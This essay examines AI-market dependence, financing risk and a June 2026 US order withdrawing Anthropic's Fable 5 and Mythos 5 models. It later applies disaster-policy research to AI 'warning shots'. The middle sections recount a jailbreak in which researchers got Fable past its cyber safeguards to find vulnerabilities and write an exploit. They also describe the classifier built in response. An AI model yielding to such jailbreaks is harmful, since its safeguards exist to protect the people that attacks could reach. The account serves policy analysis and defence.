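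So both dependence and substitutability were rising, and the formula's result depends on which rose faster. If Ramp counted customers the same way in both months, the share of businesses that paid Anthropic but not OpenAI went from roughly 4% in January to 12% in April. The number of Anthropic customers was growing faster than the number of them that also had an account with OpenAI. This rough calculation uses rounded figures over three months, but it goes against the hopeful case in the table, in which switching improves faster than use grows.

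A company with two suppliers also doesn't necessarily have a backup. Ramp suggests that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, with the company paying for both. If the engineers' supplier fails, the company's contract with the other supplier saves it some days of paperwork, but it still has to move and test the engineers' tools.

Cheaper models are also improving customers' position, because several suppliers can handle work that needs only a mid-range model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the most advanced models' share of business use fell from a peak of 53% in August 2026 to 45% in early September, partly because companies had made a cheaper model the default for their staff. Similarly, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found that when Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June, most of the programmers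 who had used it moved to an older Anthropic model. That option would disappear if Anthropic itself went offline.

Open models, which customers can download and run themselves, would offer the strongest protection because no supplier can switch them off. Few American businesses seem to use them. Only 6.4% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used a platform that offers open models, and Ramp thinks the share using the models themselves is lower, because these platforms also sell access to closed ones.

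### What investors and lenders lose

Customers can switch developers easily, which protects them but makes a developer's income less secure. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that the effective price American businesses paid for a million tokens (the word fragments developers bill by) fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Income is also concentrated. The 1% of businesses that spend the most provide about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies, and in August they cut their spending per employee by almost 10%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, called this a "crack in the AI thesis" but not a bursting bubble, and noted that many engineers take August off.

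The harm a developer's failure would do beyond its own shareholders depends largely on who financed it and how. Suppose a company owns data centres worth $10 billion and they lose half their value. If shareholders put up all the money, they are $5 billion poorer and will spend somewhat less, but nobody has to repay anything. If shareholders put up $1 billion and lenders $9 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose $4 billion. A lender that has itself borrowed most of its money may then have to sell other assets or refuse loans to sound businesses, and people outside the AI industry may lose their jobs as a result.

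The United States went through both kinds of crash within a decade. Between 2000 and 2002 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value, and the economy barely shrank. House prices fell by a much smaller percentage after 2006, but households and banks had borrowed heavily against them, and the worst recession since the 1930s followed. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found the same pattern across 17 countries and 140 years. Bubbles in share or house prices made a financial crisis more likely when lending boomed alongside them, and the recessions that followed were deeper and the recoveries slower. Housing bubbles built on credit were especially dangerous.

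The AI boom began as the safer kind, because large technology companies paid for data centres out of their profits. That started to change in 2025. Morgan Stanley estimated in mid-2025 that the world would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028, and that big technology companies could pay for only about half from their own cash. Most of the rest would be debt, much of it from private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system.

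A deal that Meta made in October 2025 shows how the risk of building a data centre can pass to lenders. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, bond investors supplied most of the money, and Meta rents the building. If Meta left, the bondholders would depend on a guarantee from Meta that covers part of any fall in the building's value. Meta can easily afford this guarantee, but a developer that loses money every year could not, and its landlord's lenders are relying on its future sales.

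Many companies can depend on a single AI developer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly on computing power. It expected to end that year with sales running at a little over $20 billion annually. If OpenAI failed, the firms that had borrowed to build data centers for it would need new tenants. They might find them quickly if rivals were short of computing power. But if OpenAI had failed because demand for AI was disappointing, its rivals would not want the data centers either.

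The most widely quoted estimate for the economy as a whole comes from Gita Gopinath, former second-in-command of the International Monetary Fund. In *The Economist* in October 2025, she calculated that a fall in share prices as steep as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's national output, and investors elsewhere more than $15 trillion. The losses would be this large because shares had risen so much and households in America and abroad had put more of their wealth into them. She expected American consumption growth to drop by 3.5 percentage points and output growth by about two points, before counting any fall in investment.

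The fall in investment could be substantial. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computers, related equipment and software was only about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. AI's true contribution was smaller, because this category includes much besides AI and America imports a lot of the equipment. Even so, a halt in building data centres would remove one of the economy's main sources of growth just as households felt poorer.

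Gopinath's figures are for a crash of the whole stock market, which the failure of one developer would not necessarily cause. If the company lost out to competitors, its customers and much of its market value would pass to them. Her estimate would be relevant if investors took the failure as bad news about the entire industry.

Financial exposure does not have to keep growing. If AI earns enough to repay what companies borrowed to build it, lenders will be safer in 2032 than in 2026, and a developer that fails then may simply have lost to competitors. Arguments for an early crash, such as Baker's, therefore depend on the investment being unsound. An early crash also interrupts projects that would have paid off. After the dot-com crash, other companies bought the unused fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for many years. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so less could be salvaged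 after an AI crash.

### The expectation of a rescue

A late failure may also be larger because a company can take on more risk once it seems too important to fail. People lend to it as though the government stood behind it.

Suppose a lender is considering a $10 billion loan to an AI developer and sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the developer will fail and repay only half. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the lender asks for five percentage points of extra interest, which makes the developer more cautious about borrowing. Now suppose the lender believes there is an 80% chance that the government would cover the loss. The expected loss falls to $100 million a year, and one point of extra interest is enough. The developer can afford to borrow several times as much and build for a level of demand that may never come. Its shareholders keep the profit if the demand comes,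 but taxpayers bear most of the loss if it doesn't, and that loss is now several times larger.

In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, and a senior regulator told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in a 1990 study that those banks' shares rose in response. Investors evidently thought the implied guarantee was worth money. This confirms that rescuing one company changes the price of risk for others like it, though it does not prove that the banks then took more risk.

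The idea of a rescue has already come up in AI. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" for financing AI chips. After an outcry, she said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres and that if it failed, others would carry on the work. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout because America had, by his count, at least five leading developers and "if one fails, others will take its place."

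Sacks's argument depends on other developers being able to replace one that fails. It would be less convincing if several developers got into trouble together or if one ran something the government could not replace. A government that needs six months to stop using a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Claude, would find it hard to let creditors shut down that supplier's computers within a week. Lenders can work this out too, so anyone's promise of no bailouts becomes less believable as the government's dependence grows.

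This gives the strongest financial reason for preferring an early failure to a late one. If a government lets a developer's investors lose their money while it can still afford to, other lenders learn to be careful. An early rescue would teach them the opposite and could make the next failure worse. Whatever a crash might do for the prospects of regulation, its effect on risk-taking therefore depends on who pays for it, not just on when it happens.

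Besides rescuing a developer or letting it collapse, a government could keep its models running under a temporary administrator, let the shareholders lose everything and make the lenders take a share of the losses. American regulators routinely protect depositors this way when a small bank fails. An AI developer would be harder to handle, because running its models costs a great deal every day and its best engineers could leave within a week. But under such an arrangement, users' dependence on the models would do less to protect investors.

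### Whether late 2026 is still early

Adoption figures make dependence look further advanced than spending figures do. According to Ramp, 43.8% of American businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI in August 2026. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the median business in its data spent only $11.95 per employee on AI in July. A firm that spends $12 a month per worker on AI has probably not reorganized around it. Losing it would annoy some employees and delay some work, but most of the firm's procedures, and the people who know them, would still be in place.

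A three-week outage would already be serious for the heaviest users. The top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,205 per employee in August, a rate of about $86,000 a year, which is enough to hire another person for each current employee. Switching might not help these firms much, because they buy so much computing power that a rival could struggle to supply them all at once.

Spending can overstate or understate dependence. A cheap service can be vital, as email is for many businesses. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses, and its figures miss dependence that runs through other companies' products. A dentist who pays no AI developer may use booking software that calls a model for every appointment. Some of the biggest spenders may well be companies that sell such software, in which case the dentist shares their exposure without knowing it.

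Late 2026 still seems early for most users. Short outages happen every week and do limited damage, nearly everyone can reach another good model, and most organisations still employ people who remember how to do the work. It is less clearly early for software development, where many people already refuse to work without AI, or for the Pentagon. The harm from losing a leading developer would grow most if organisations moved from using AI to build systems to using it inside systems that run all day. Adoption figures will not show how far that shift has gone.

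For investors, it was already doubtful in 2025 that a setback would count as early. Gopinath estimated that American households could lose an amount equal to about 70% of a year's output, at a time when the typical business spent almost nothing on AI. Share prices reflect what people expect AI to earn over decades, so investors can have a lot at stake years before AI is widely used. A crash now might still do less harm than one after several more years of borrowing, but it would be too large for society to learn from calmly.

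## What the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release, then let the company restore them less than three weeks later. The order was legally separate from the Pentagon's designation. The withdrawal resembles the early setback the argument describes, because a leading developer lost its best product while nearly all its customers could manage without it.

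### The order and its reversal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Americans could still legally use them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept running.

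On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

The government acted because of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, defended the order. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that if Fable's safeguards failed, the public would have the hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had said needed regulation.

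Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic added that probably no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, so treating any narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop almost every new release.

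Anthropic seems to have the better case on this jailbreak. It says the Commerce Department's own testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The remedy was also a poor fit for the worry, since a ban on foreigners would still have let Americans use the supposed cyberweapon. Gizmodo reported that the order did not mention cybersecurity and instead cited a rule about military-intelligence uses. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

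Still, officials had some reason to stop first and investigate afterwards, because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that a British government institute had already found a substantial jailbreak in Fable. It had also reported progress towards a "universal" one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

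### What nineteen days cost

Most users lost very little. Fable had been available to them for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. Hua found that most programmers moved to an older Anthropic model. In the formula for users' losses, the share of work that could not be moved was close to zero.

The loss may have been more serious for the Glasswing partners, who went without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Any security flaw they would have found with it in that time stayed open longer, and sales figures would not measure that harm.

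Fable's share of sales gives a rough estimate of what Anthropic itself lost. In the month after its return, Fable accounted for 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp. Anthropic's sales in May were running at $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day (Hammond, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). If Fable would have earned the same share in June, nineteen days of its sales were worth about $280 million, or 7% of Anthropic's sales for a month. Anthropic probably lost less than that, because many customers would have spent some of the money on its older models.

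Hammond reports that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's decision, and then rebounded. By July, sales were running at $65 billion a year, implying growth of about 18% a month since May, compared with well over 30% a month earlier in the year. The order can explain only part of this slowdown, because growth of 30% a month could not have lasted long.

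Later results were also mixed. Revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blamed strong competition from OpenAI, the poor reception of several Claude models, a possible summer lull, and Fable's data-retention rules, which put some customers off. Ramp's economist attributed those rules to the Trump administration. But in its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days as its own policy, so this drawback seems to have existed before the shutdown.

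For investors, the ban mainly made bad outcomes look more likely. While it was in force, the forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated that Anthropic might be worth only about $627 billion after 90 days if things went badly. When the ban ended, the firm raised this figure to about $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It estimated that lifting the ban undid between half and three quarters of the drop in its pessimistic estimate. The rest remained because the government could impose another ban. Anthropic warns of this risk in its share prospectus, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

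### Whether customers prepared for a longer loss

Customers had just learned that a product could be withdrawn on a Friday evening without notice. The letter that lifted the controls offered little reassurance because, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out, it reserves the right to reimpose the controls, sets no criteria for doing so and gives customers no protection. A customer who took the warning seriously might have left Anthropic, signed up with a second supplier or started running an open model.

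Businesses did not leave Anthropic. The table gives the share of American businesses in Ramp's data that paid each company. The June figures are the July figures minus the changes Ramp reported for July.

| | April | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.4% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| OpenAI | 32.3% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |

If Ramp counted customers the same way throughout, Anthropic gained slightly more than OpenAI between April and June, even though the shutdown covered more than half of June. It also gained more in July, after customers had time to react.

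These figures don't show how many firms added a second supplier. About half the businesses that used either company were already using both in the spring, and the shutdown gave the others little reason to do the same, because an older Claude model could do the work.

A second American supplier would also have offered less protection than it seemed to. It would have helped a customer if one company had a fault, but the government could restrict both. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. It did not get approval for a general release until 8 July, so in the last days of June the public could use neither company's newest model.

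Open models would have avoided this risk, but the shutdown does not seem to have drawn many businesses to them. Among businesses that buy AI, the share using platforms that offer open models rose by only 0.2 percentage points in July, to 6.1%. The rise continued an earlier trend and came from businesses that already spent heavily on AI. Ramp found that first-time buyers were still choosing the American developers.

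Price explains the changes in spending better than fear of another shutdown does. Fable cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model. Fable made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Fear of relying on a model the government had already withdrawn once could also have reduced Fable's share, but the government had held back GPT-5.6 too.

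Customers who avoided Fable also mostly stayed with Anthropic. The older Opus 4.8 took 28% of spending on Anthropic's models in July, the largest share, according to Ramp figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Opus 5, a cheaper model that came out in late July, overtook Fable within a month. Choosing another new Anthropic model would have made sense for someone trying to save money, but not for someone worried about the company's relations with the government. The analysts and investors whom Hammond interviewed also thought price and performance mattered more than politics.

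*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, by the financial technology company Slash, reports that its customers' spending on AI fell by 39% from May to June and then more than doubled in July. Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 48% in June to 68% in July. The timing fits the shutdown, but the fall was far too large to have been caused by losing a model that had been on sale for three days. Slash describes the monthly changes as volatile and does not publish how many customers the figures cover, so a few large customers may be responsible.

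Some companies may have drawn a different lesson. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of employees who use AI. Such checks would help a company obey the next order, but not keep working without the model.

The evidence does not show that customers would ignore a more painful loss. A firm that gets through a shutdown by choosing another model from a menu has little reason to pay for a backup. A small effect from the shutdown would also be hard to detect, because prices fell and new models came out in the same weeks. And unlike Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the shutdown left no unaffected users for comparison.

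### The warning to other countries

Foreigners had more reason than Americans to take the shutdown as a warning. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only Americans would have kept Fable. The ban might then have lasted much longer, since fewer American customers would have complained. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, called the order "a very good version of a very bad thing" because he expected it to fail over the harm it did inside the United States. A government that wanted to keep its best AI from foreigners could design a more effective order next time.

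Other countries can do little about this in the short run. Leicht advised Europe to negotiate for access, especially for vital security needs, and to look for ways to gain leverage. Mowshowitz observed that a European model would have helped in June only if it had been much better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Europeans could still use. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might turn to domestic models, but noted that China had some while Europe had "no real answer". Ramp's figures cover American businesses, so they cannot show whether foreign firms turned elsewhere.

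The order also threatened the work of foreign researchers, on whom American developers rely. Yo Shavit, who works at OpenAI, warned that unless the policy changed, colleagues on visas would probably lose access to internal models within months and be unable to do their jobs. If they then left for laboratories abroad, a measure meant to keep a capability inside the United States would have helped to spread it, but the government lifted the order before it became clear whether any of this would happen.

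### Tighter safeguards and informal licensing

To return Fable to the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in ordinary programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, users lost some of the model's usefulness for very little extra safety.

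The work on judging jailbreaks may prove more valuable. Anthropic began drafting a common scale of severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It would probably look worrying on the last question, since anyone might think of it, but it would score very low on the first, because weaker models could do the same. A scale like this might have helped officials and Anthropic see what they disagreed about before the order went out. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores, so governments may want their own experts to check the scores.

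The larger change was in how the government treats new models. On 2 June, a week before Fable's release, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that it told the security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

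Ten days later the government withdrew Fable, and by the end of the month OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models.

The policy analyst Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. He sets out the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. No single step amounted to licensing, he writes, but after June every developer knew what might happen to a company that declined a request. OpenAI's agreement was therefore voluntary only in a weak sense.

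Conner's description seems fair for the most advanced models, though the June shutdown alone did not create the system. The government was already building a review process because of the hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model. The shutdown added a credible threat, so developers could hardly refuse what had been an invitation.

The system's rules remain secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August without publishing it, and that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. In October Conner still could not find out which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with allied governments. He worries that a president could use such a system to favour a company that the president's family had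 invested in, or to give one political party early access to a new model before an election.

The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A Chinese developer can therefore publish a capable model for anyone to download while an American competitor waits for permission. If the gap between them is small, the approvals will protect the public for only a few months.

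Many critics of the June order accept its basic aim. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had created the worst version of licensing, an arbitrary one that acts after a model is released. But an informal system is convenient for the officials who run it, and a developer on good terms with them may also come to prefer it, so the system may become harder to replace the longer Congress waits.

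### Whether it was a good time

People who want governments to restrain AI disagreed about whether to welcome the shutdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, saw it as evidence against the belief that governments will never hinder AI. "Inaction yesterday does not imply inaction today," he wrote, arguing that a ban on superintelligence could come as suddenly as the export-control order had.

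One event is enough to support this claim, because a single example disproves "never". In June a government took a leading developer's best model off the market within hours. But the government used an existing power against one company and relented within three weeks. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind every developer for years, in several countries, against far greater commercial pressure. Soares himself said the hard part would be getting leaders to understand enough to act sensibly and in time.

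His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to celebrate. "I can’t tell today whether this ends up good or bad," he wrote. He thought the order undermined the idea that no government would dare to give AI companies instructions, and that it might make investors warier of paying for ever larger models. But it also singled out one company and seemed likely to be overturned. He cared about where things would stand a year later. After six months, Anthropic's growth makes it hard to see the effect he hoped for on investors, but the informal licensing system has outlasted the order.

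Mowshowitz was more pessimistic. He accepted that some good might come of the order, but thought that "the default is that a bad thing ends up being a bad thing". This is a useful objection to the general case for early setbacks, because the harm from a clumsy order is immediate and fairly certain, while the benefit depends on several later events, such as officials recognising their mistake and Congress writing a better law. He also worried that developers would now have a reason to hide what their models can do. If they did, the government would know less about the next dangerous model than it had known about Fable.

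The most direct challenge to "better early than late" came from a commentator who writes as Tenobrus. He liked the speed of the government's action in principle, but thought it showed every other country, including America's closest allies, that the United States would not share its advantage in AI. Although he expected them to learn this eventually, he thought "it would have been better to delay as long as possible", because countries that feel shut out will race to build their own models.

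Whether he is right depends partly on whose interests count. An early warning is valuable to a country that relies on American models, because it may need ten years to build data centres, train researchers and find other suppliers. Someone who fears a race to superintelligence would see that preparation as dangerous. A later warning would leave the country less able to protect itself, but also less able to join the race.

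## How an incident turns into reform

Within weeks, the June shutdown changed how the US government treats new AI models, partly because officials already had the legal power to act and had begun to design a review process. Governments are less prepared for most incidents. Before an incident leads to reform, people have to notice it and roughly agree on its cause. Somebody needs a workable proposal, a coalition has to back it, and an institution has to carry it out. A failure at any step can stop the reform. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, only about a third of incidents would lead to reform.

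### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known account of this process in the 1980s. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately: the problems people worry about, the policy ideas that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and public opinion. Birkland, Camilleri and Warnement (2014) explain in *Idea Emergence Agenda Change, and Learning* that a "window of opportunity" opens when at least two of these streams come together.

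The invented three-week outage puts the problem on every front page. If civil servants drafted a rule on backup suppliers last year, and the governing party wants to look tough on technology companies, the rule might pass in a month. Without a draft, officials may still be writing one when the public loses interest.

Kingdon's account also explains why a reform may fit the incident badly. Advocates often start with a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. A senator who has wanted a state-owned data centre for years will present it as the answer to an outage, and would have done the same after a cyberattack.

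Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, made Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event testable. He defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, where the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time. This is why a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 fatal car accidents.

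### Noticing the event and agreeing on its cause

Harm from AI, like harm from car accidents, is often scattered. If 40 hospitals each report a minor error by the same model, none of the reports may look serious on its own. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the European Union's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which count incidents together if they have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI could turn the 40 minor reports into one serious alert. But governments would first have to agree on what to report, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has found that definitions of an "AI incident" vary widely.

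Once people notice an event, they argue about why it happened. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, lists three competing explanations for the Exxon Valdez tanker's 1989 oil spill off Alaska: an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. If the captain alone was to blame, the company could replace him and keep the same ships. Congress took a broader view and, less than seventeen months after the spill, passed a law requiring new tankers to have double hulls.

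AI developers may not know the cause themselves. If Anyone Builds It contrasts them with NASA's engineers. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, the engineers traced it to probable faults in the wiring and cooling system, found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse, and could then redesign the spacecraft. A developer whose model misbehaves usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it.

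Developers can also choose how much to reveal. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 48 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In each case, an organisation allegedly responsible had responded publicly. Acknowledging the incident counted as a response, even without an explanation.

Reform is sometimes possible without a full explanation of the incident. A legislature can make a company pay for the harm its model does without knowing which part of the model caused it. People mainly need to agree on who should have prevented the harm.

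### Having a proposal ready

Few of the aviation-security measures Congress adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were new. The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA flight 800 in 1996 had already prompted debate about many of them. Birkland calls these earlier disasters "dress rehearsals" because they produced ideas that Congress could use later. Even a misread event can produce proposals, since investigators eventually traced the TWA explosion to a fuel tank rather than an attack.

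Birkland and colleagues suggest that governments often fail to learn from disasters because they lack ideas rather than willingness. Some people in AI safety reason similarly that if a government might respond to an incident either well or badly, those who draft rules beforehand could decide how it responds. Decisions made in advance would also be less exposed to panic and to pressure from whoever stands to gain. It is also easier to ask a government to respond to a failure that has happened than to act on a forecast.

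*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers one detailed proposal. Developers would decide in advance which events count as incidents and would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The agency could then examine the AI system, help contain the danger and recommend better security.

A proposal that is ready when an incident happens isn't necessarily a good one, because people with other aims also prepare. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American invasion of Iraq. Some officials had wanted to invade before the 2001 attacks, and the attacks made it politically possible, though Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Preparation seems to affect which reform follows an incident more than whether any reform follows.

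### Winning support and carrying the reform out

The Exxon Valdez spill mobilised fishermen, environmental groups and much of the public. Natural disasters rarely produce such a coalition. Birkland describes natural disaster policy as a field of "policies without publics", in which the public does not campaign for stronger building codes and reform depends on engineers and scientists who keep asking for it.

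Even a reform that becomes law may change little. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland (2006) examines the American record on "mitigation", which means reducing the damage before a disaster happens, for example by moving houses off a floodplain. He reports that from 1988 to mid-1996, a federal mitigation programme spent less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Communities could get the money only after a disaster. Politicians had little reason to change this, because voters reward quick relief more than they reward preventing damage.

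A reform can also disappear when the government changes. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) created Project Impact, which helped towns prepare for disasters. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, supporters credited the project with limiting the damage in Seattle. The Bush administration cancelled it the same year. It was easy to cancel because it had begun as an initiative of FEMA's director and few local officials fought for it. The informal licensing of AI models has a similar weakness, since it also depends on decisions by the executive branch.

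### Why earthquakes led to more laws than hurricanes

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found the sharpest contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes. In his 2005 lecture, he matched fifteen American laws and programmes, most of them Californian, to the earthquakes that prompted them. The table groups them by earthquake.

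| Earthquake | Measures that followed | Time to first measure |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Safer schools and other buildings | Same year |
| Alaska, 1964 (with later earthquakes, including in China) | National earthquake programme | 13 years |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Limits on building near faults, safer hospitals, ground-motion instruments, a state safety commission, stronger bridges | 1 year |
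| Coalinga, 1983 | Identifying dangerous brick buildings | 3 years |
| Mexico City, 1985 | State earthquake programme, safer emergency-service buildings | 1 year |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Money to strengthen public buildings, hazard maps | 1 year |
| Northridge, 1994 | Stronger hospitals and oil terminals | Same year |

As far as Birkland could tell, Andrew in 1992 was the only hurricane with comparable influence on state policy. Florida then tightened its building code and its enforcement, and created a fund for catastrophic losses. Congress did not create a national programme on wind damage until 2004, twenty-seven years after the one for earthquakes.

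Birkland attributes the difference mainly to people and institutions. A large professional community pressed for earthquake reform for decades, while the hurricane community was small. Earthquakes also strike without warning, which makes people more afraid and more willing to prepare. California had several large earthquakes in the same place, whereas destructive hurricanes were scattered. Engineers can strengthen a building against an earthquake, but limiting hurricane damage often means telling owners not to build on the coast.

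Newspaper coverage shows how quickly attention can disappear. Birkland counted 376 *New York Times* stories about hurricanes published between January 1990 and October 2002, and only 13 were not about a particular storm. Of 345 stories about earthquakes, 210 were not tied to a particular earthquake. Reporters kept writing in quiet years about the next earthquake, so the subject was already familiar when one came.

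These results do not show how often disasters lead to reform, because the list of laws starts from reforms that passed and so leaves out every earthquake that led to no reform. Birkland and colleagues say that learning from experience is uncommon in many fields that deal with hazards. California's record therefore probably shows what is possible under good conditions rather than what usually happens.

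AI meets some of those conditions, since it has a large technical community and many of its failures come without warning. Backup suppliers and better security resemble stronger buildings, because engineers can supply them while the industry keeps growing. A limit on how capable AI may become is more like a ban on building by the sea, because it requires people to give up something valuable.

### Scoring possible AI warnings

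The LessWrong post on warning shots gives eight conditions for scoring possible incidents. In this framework, a warning succeeds if it leads governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence. The event must be likely enough to happen, and timely, so that people can still prevent something worse. It must be visceral, meaning that it makes a strong impression, and sudden, because people get used to gradual change. It must also be unexpected, since an event that people predicted gives them no reason to change their minds.

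People must also attribute the event to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. They must then turn against further AI development instead of calling for more of it, which the framework calls backlash. Finally, a legitimate response must be available and have well-placed advocates. The framework leaves this last criterion out of its scoring because it depends on preparation rather than the event.

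Every scenario it considers runs into trouble somewhere:

| Scenario | Why it might alarm people | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone start a pandemic | Sudden and deadly | AI's role is hard to prove, and people want AI's help against the disease |
| AI enters military command | Speeds up the choice of targets | Secret and gradual, and armies see mainly benefits |
| Armies or police use armed robots | Frightening footage | People get used to each step or blame the police and the manufacturer |
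| AI writes much better drone software | One drone might defeat ten older ones | Looks like normal progress, and other armies want it too |
| AI helps attack power, water or fuel supplies | Disrupts daily life | People half expect it, and call for AI to improve defence |

Two attacks that predate capable AI agents show how much reform depends on what the public experiences. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. Security specialists took it very seriously, but it made little lasting impression on anyone else. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks, federal officials required pipeline companies to report cyberattacks.

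Attribution is hardest for a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. To show that AI helped create a virus, investigators might need the developer's records of the relevant conversations. The developer might not have kept them, and the culprit might have split the work among several accounts or used an open model that nobody monitors.

According to the framework, there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, so people who want to stop superintelligence should not wait for one. This conclusion follows from a very demanding definition of success. If a cyberattack led every water company to secure its systems, the response would still count as a failure because AI development would continue, even though someone who only wanted safe water would call it a success.

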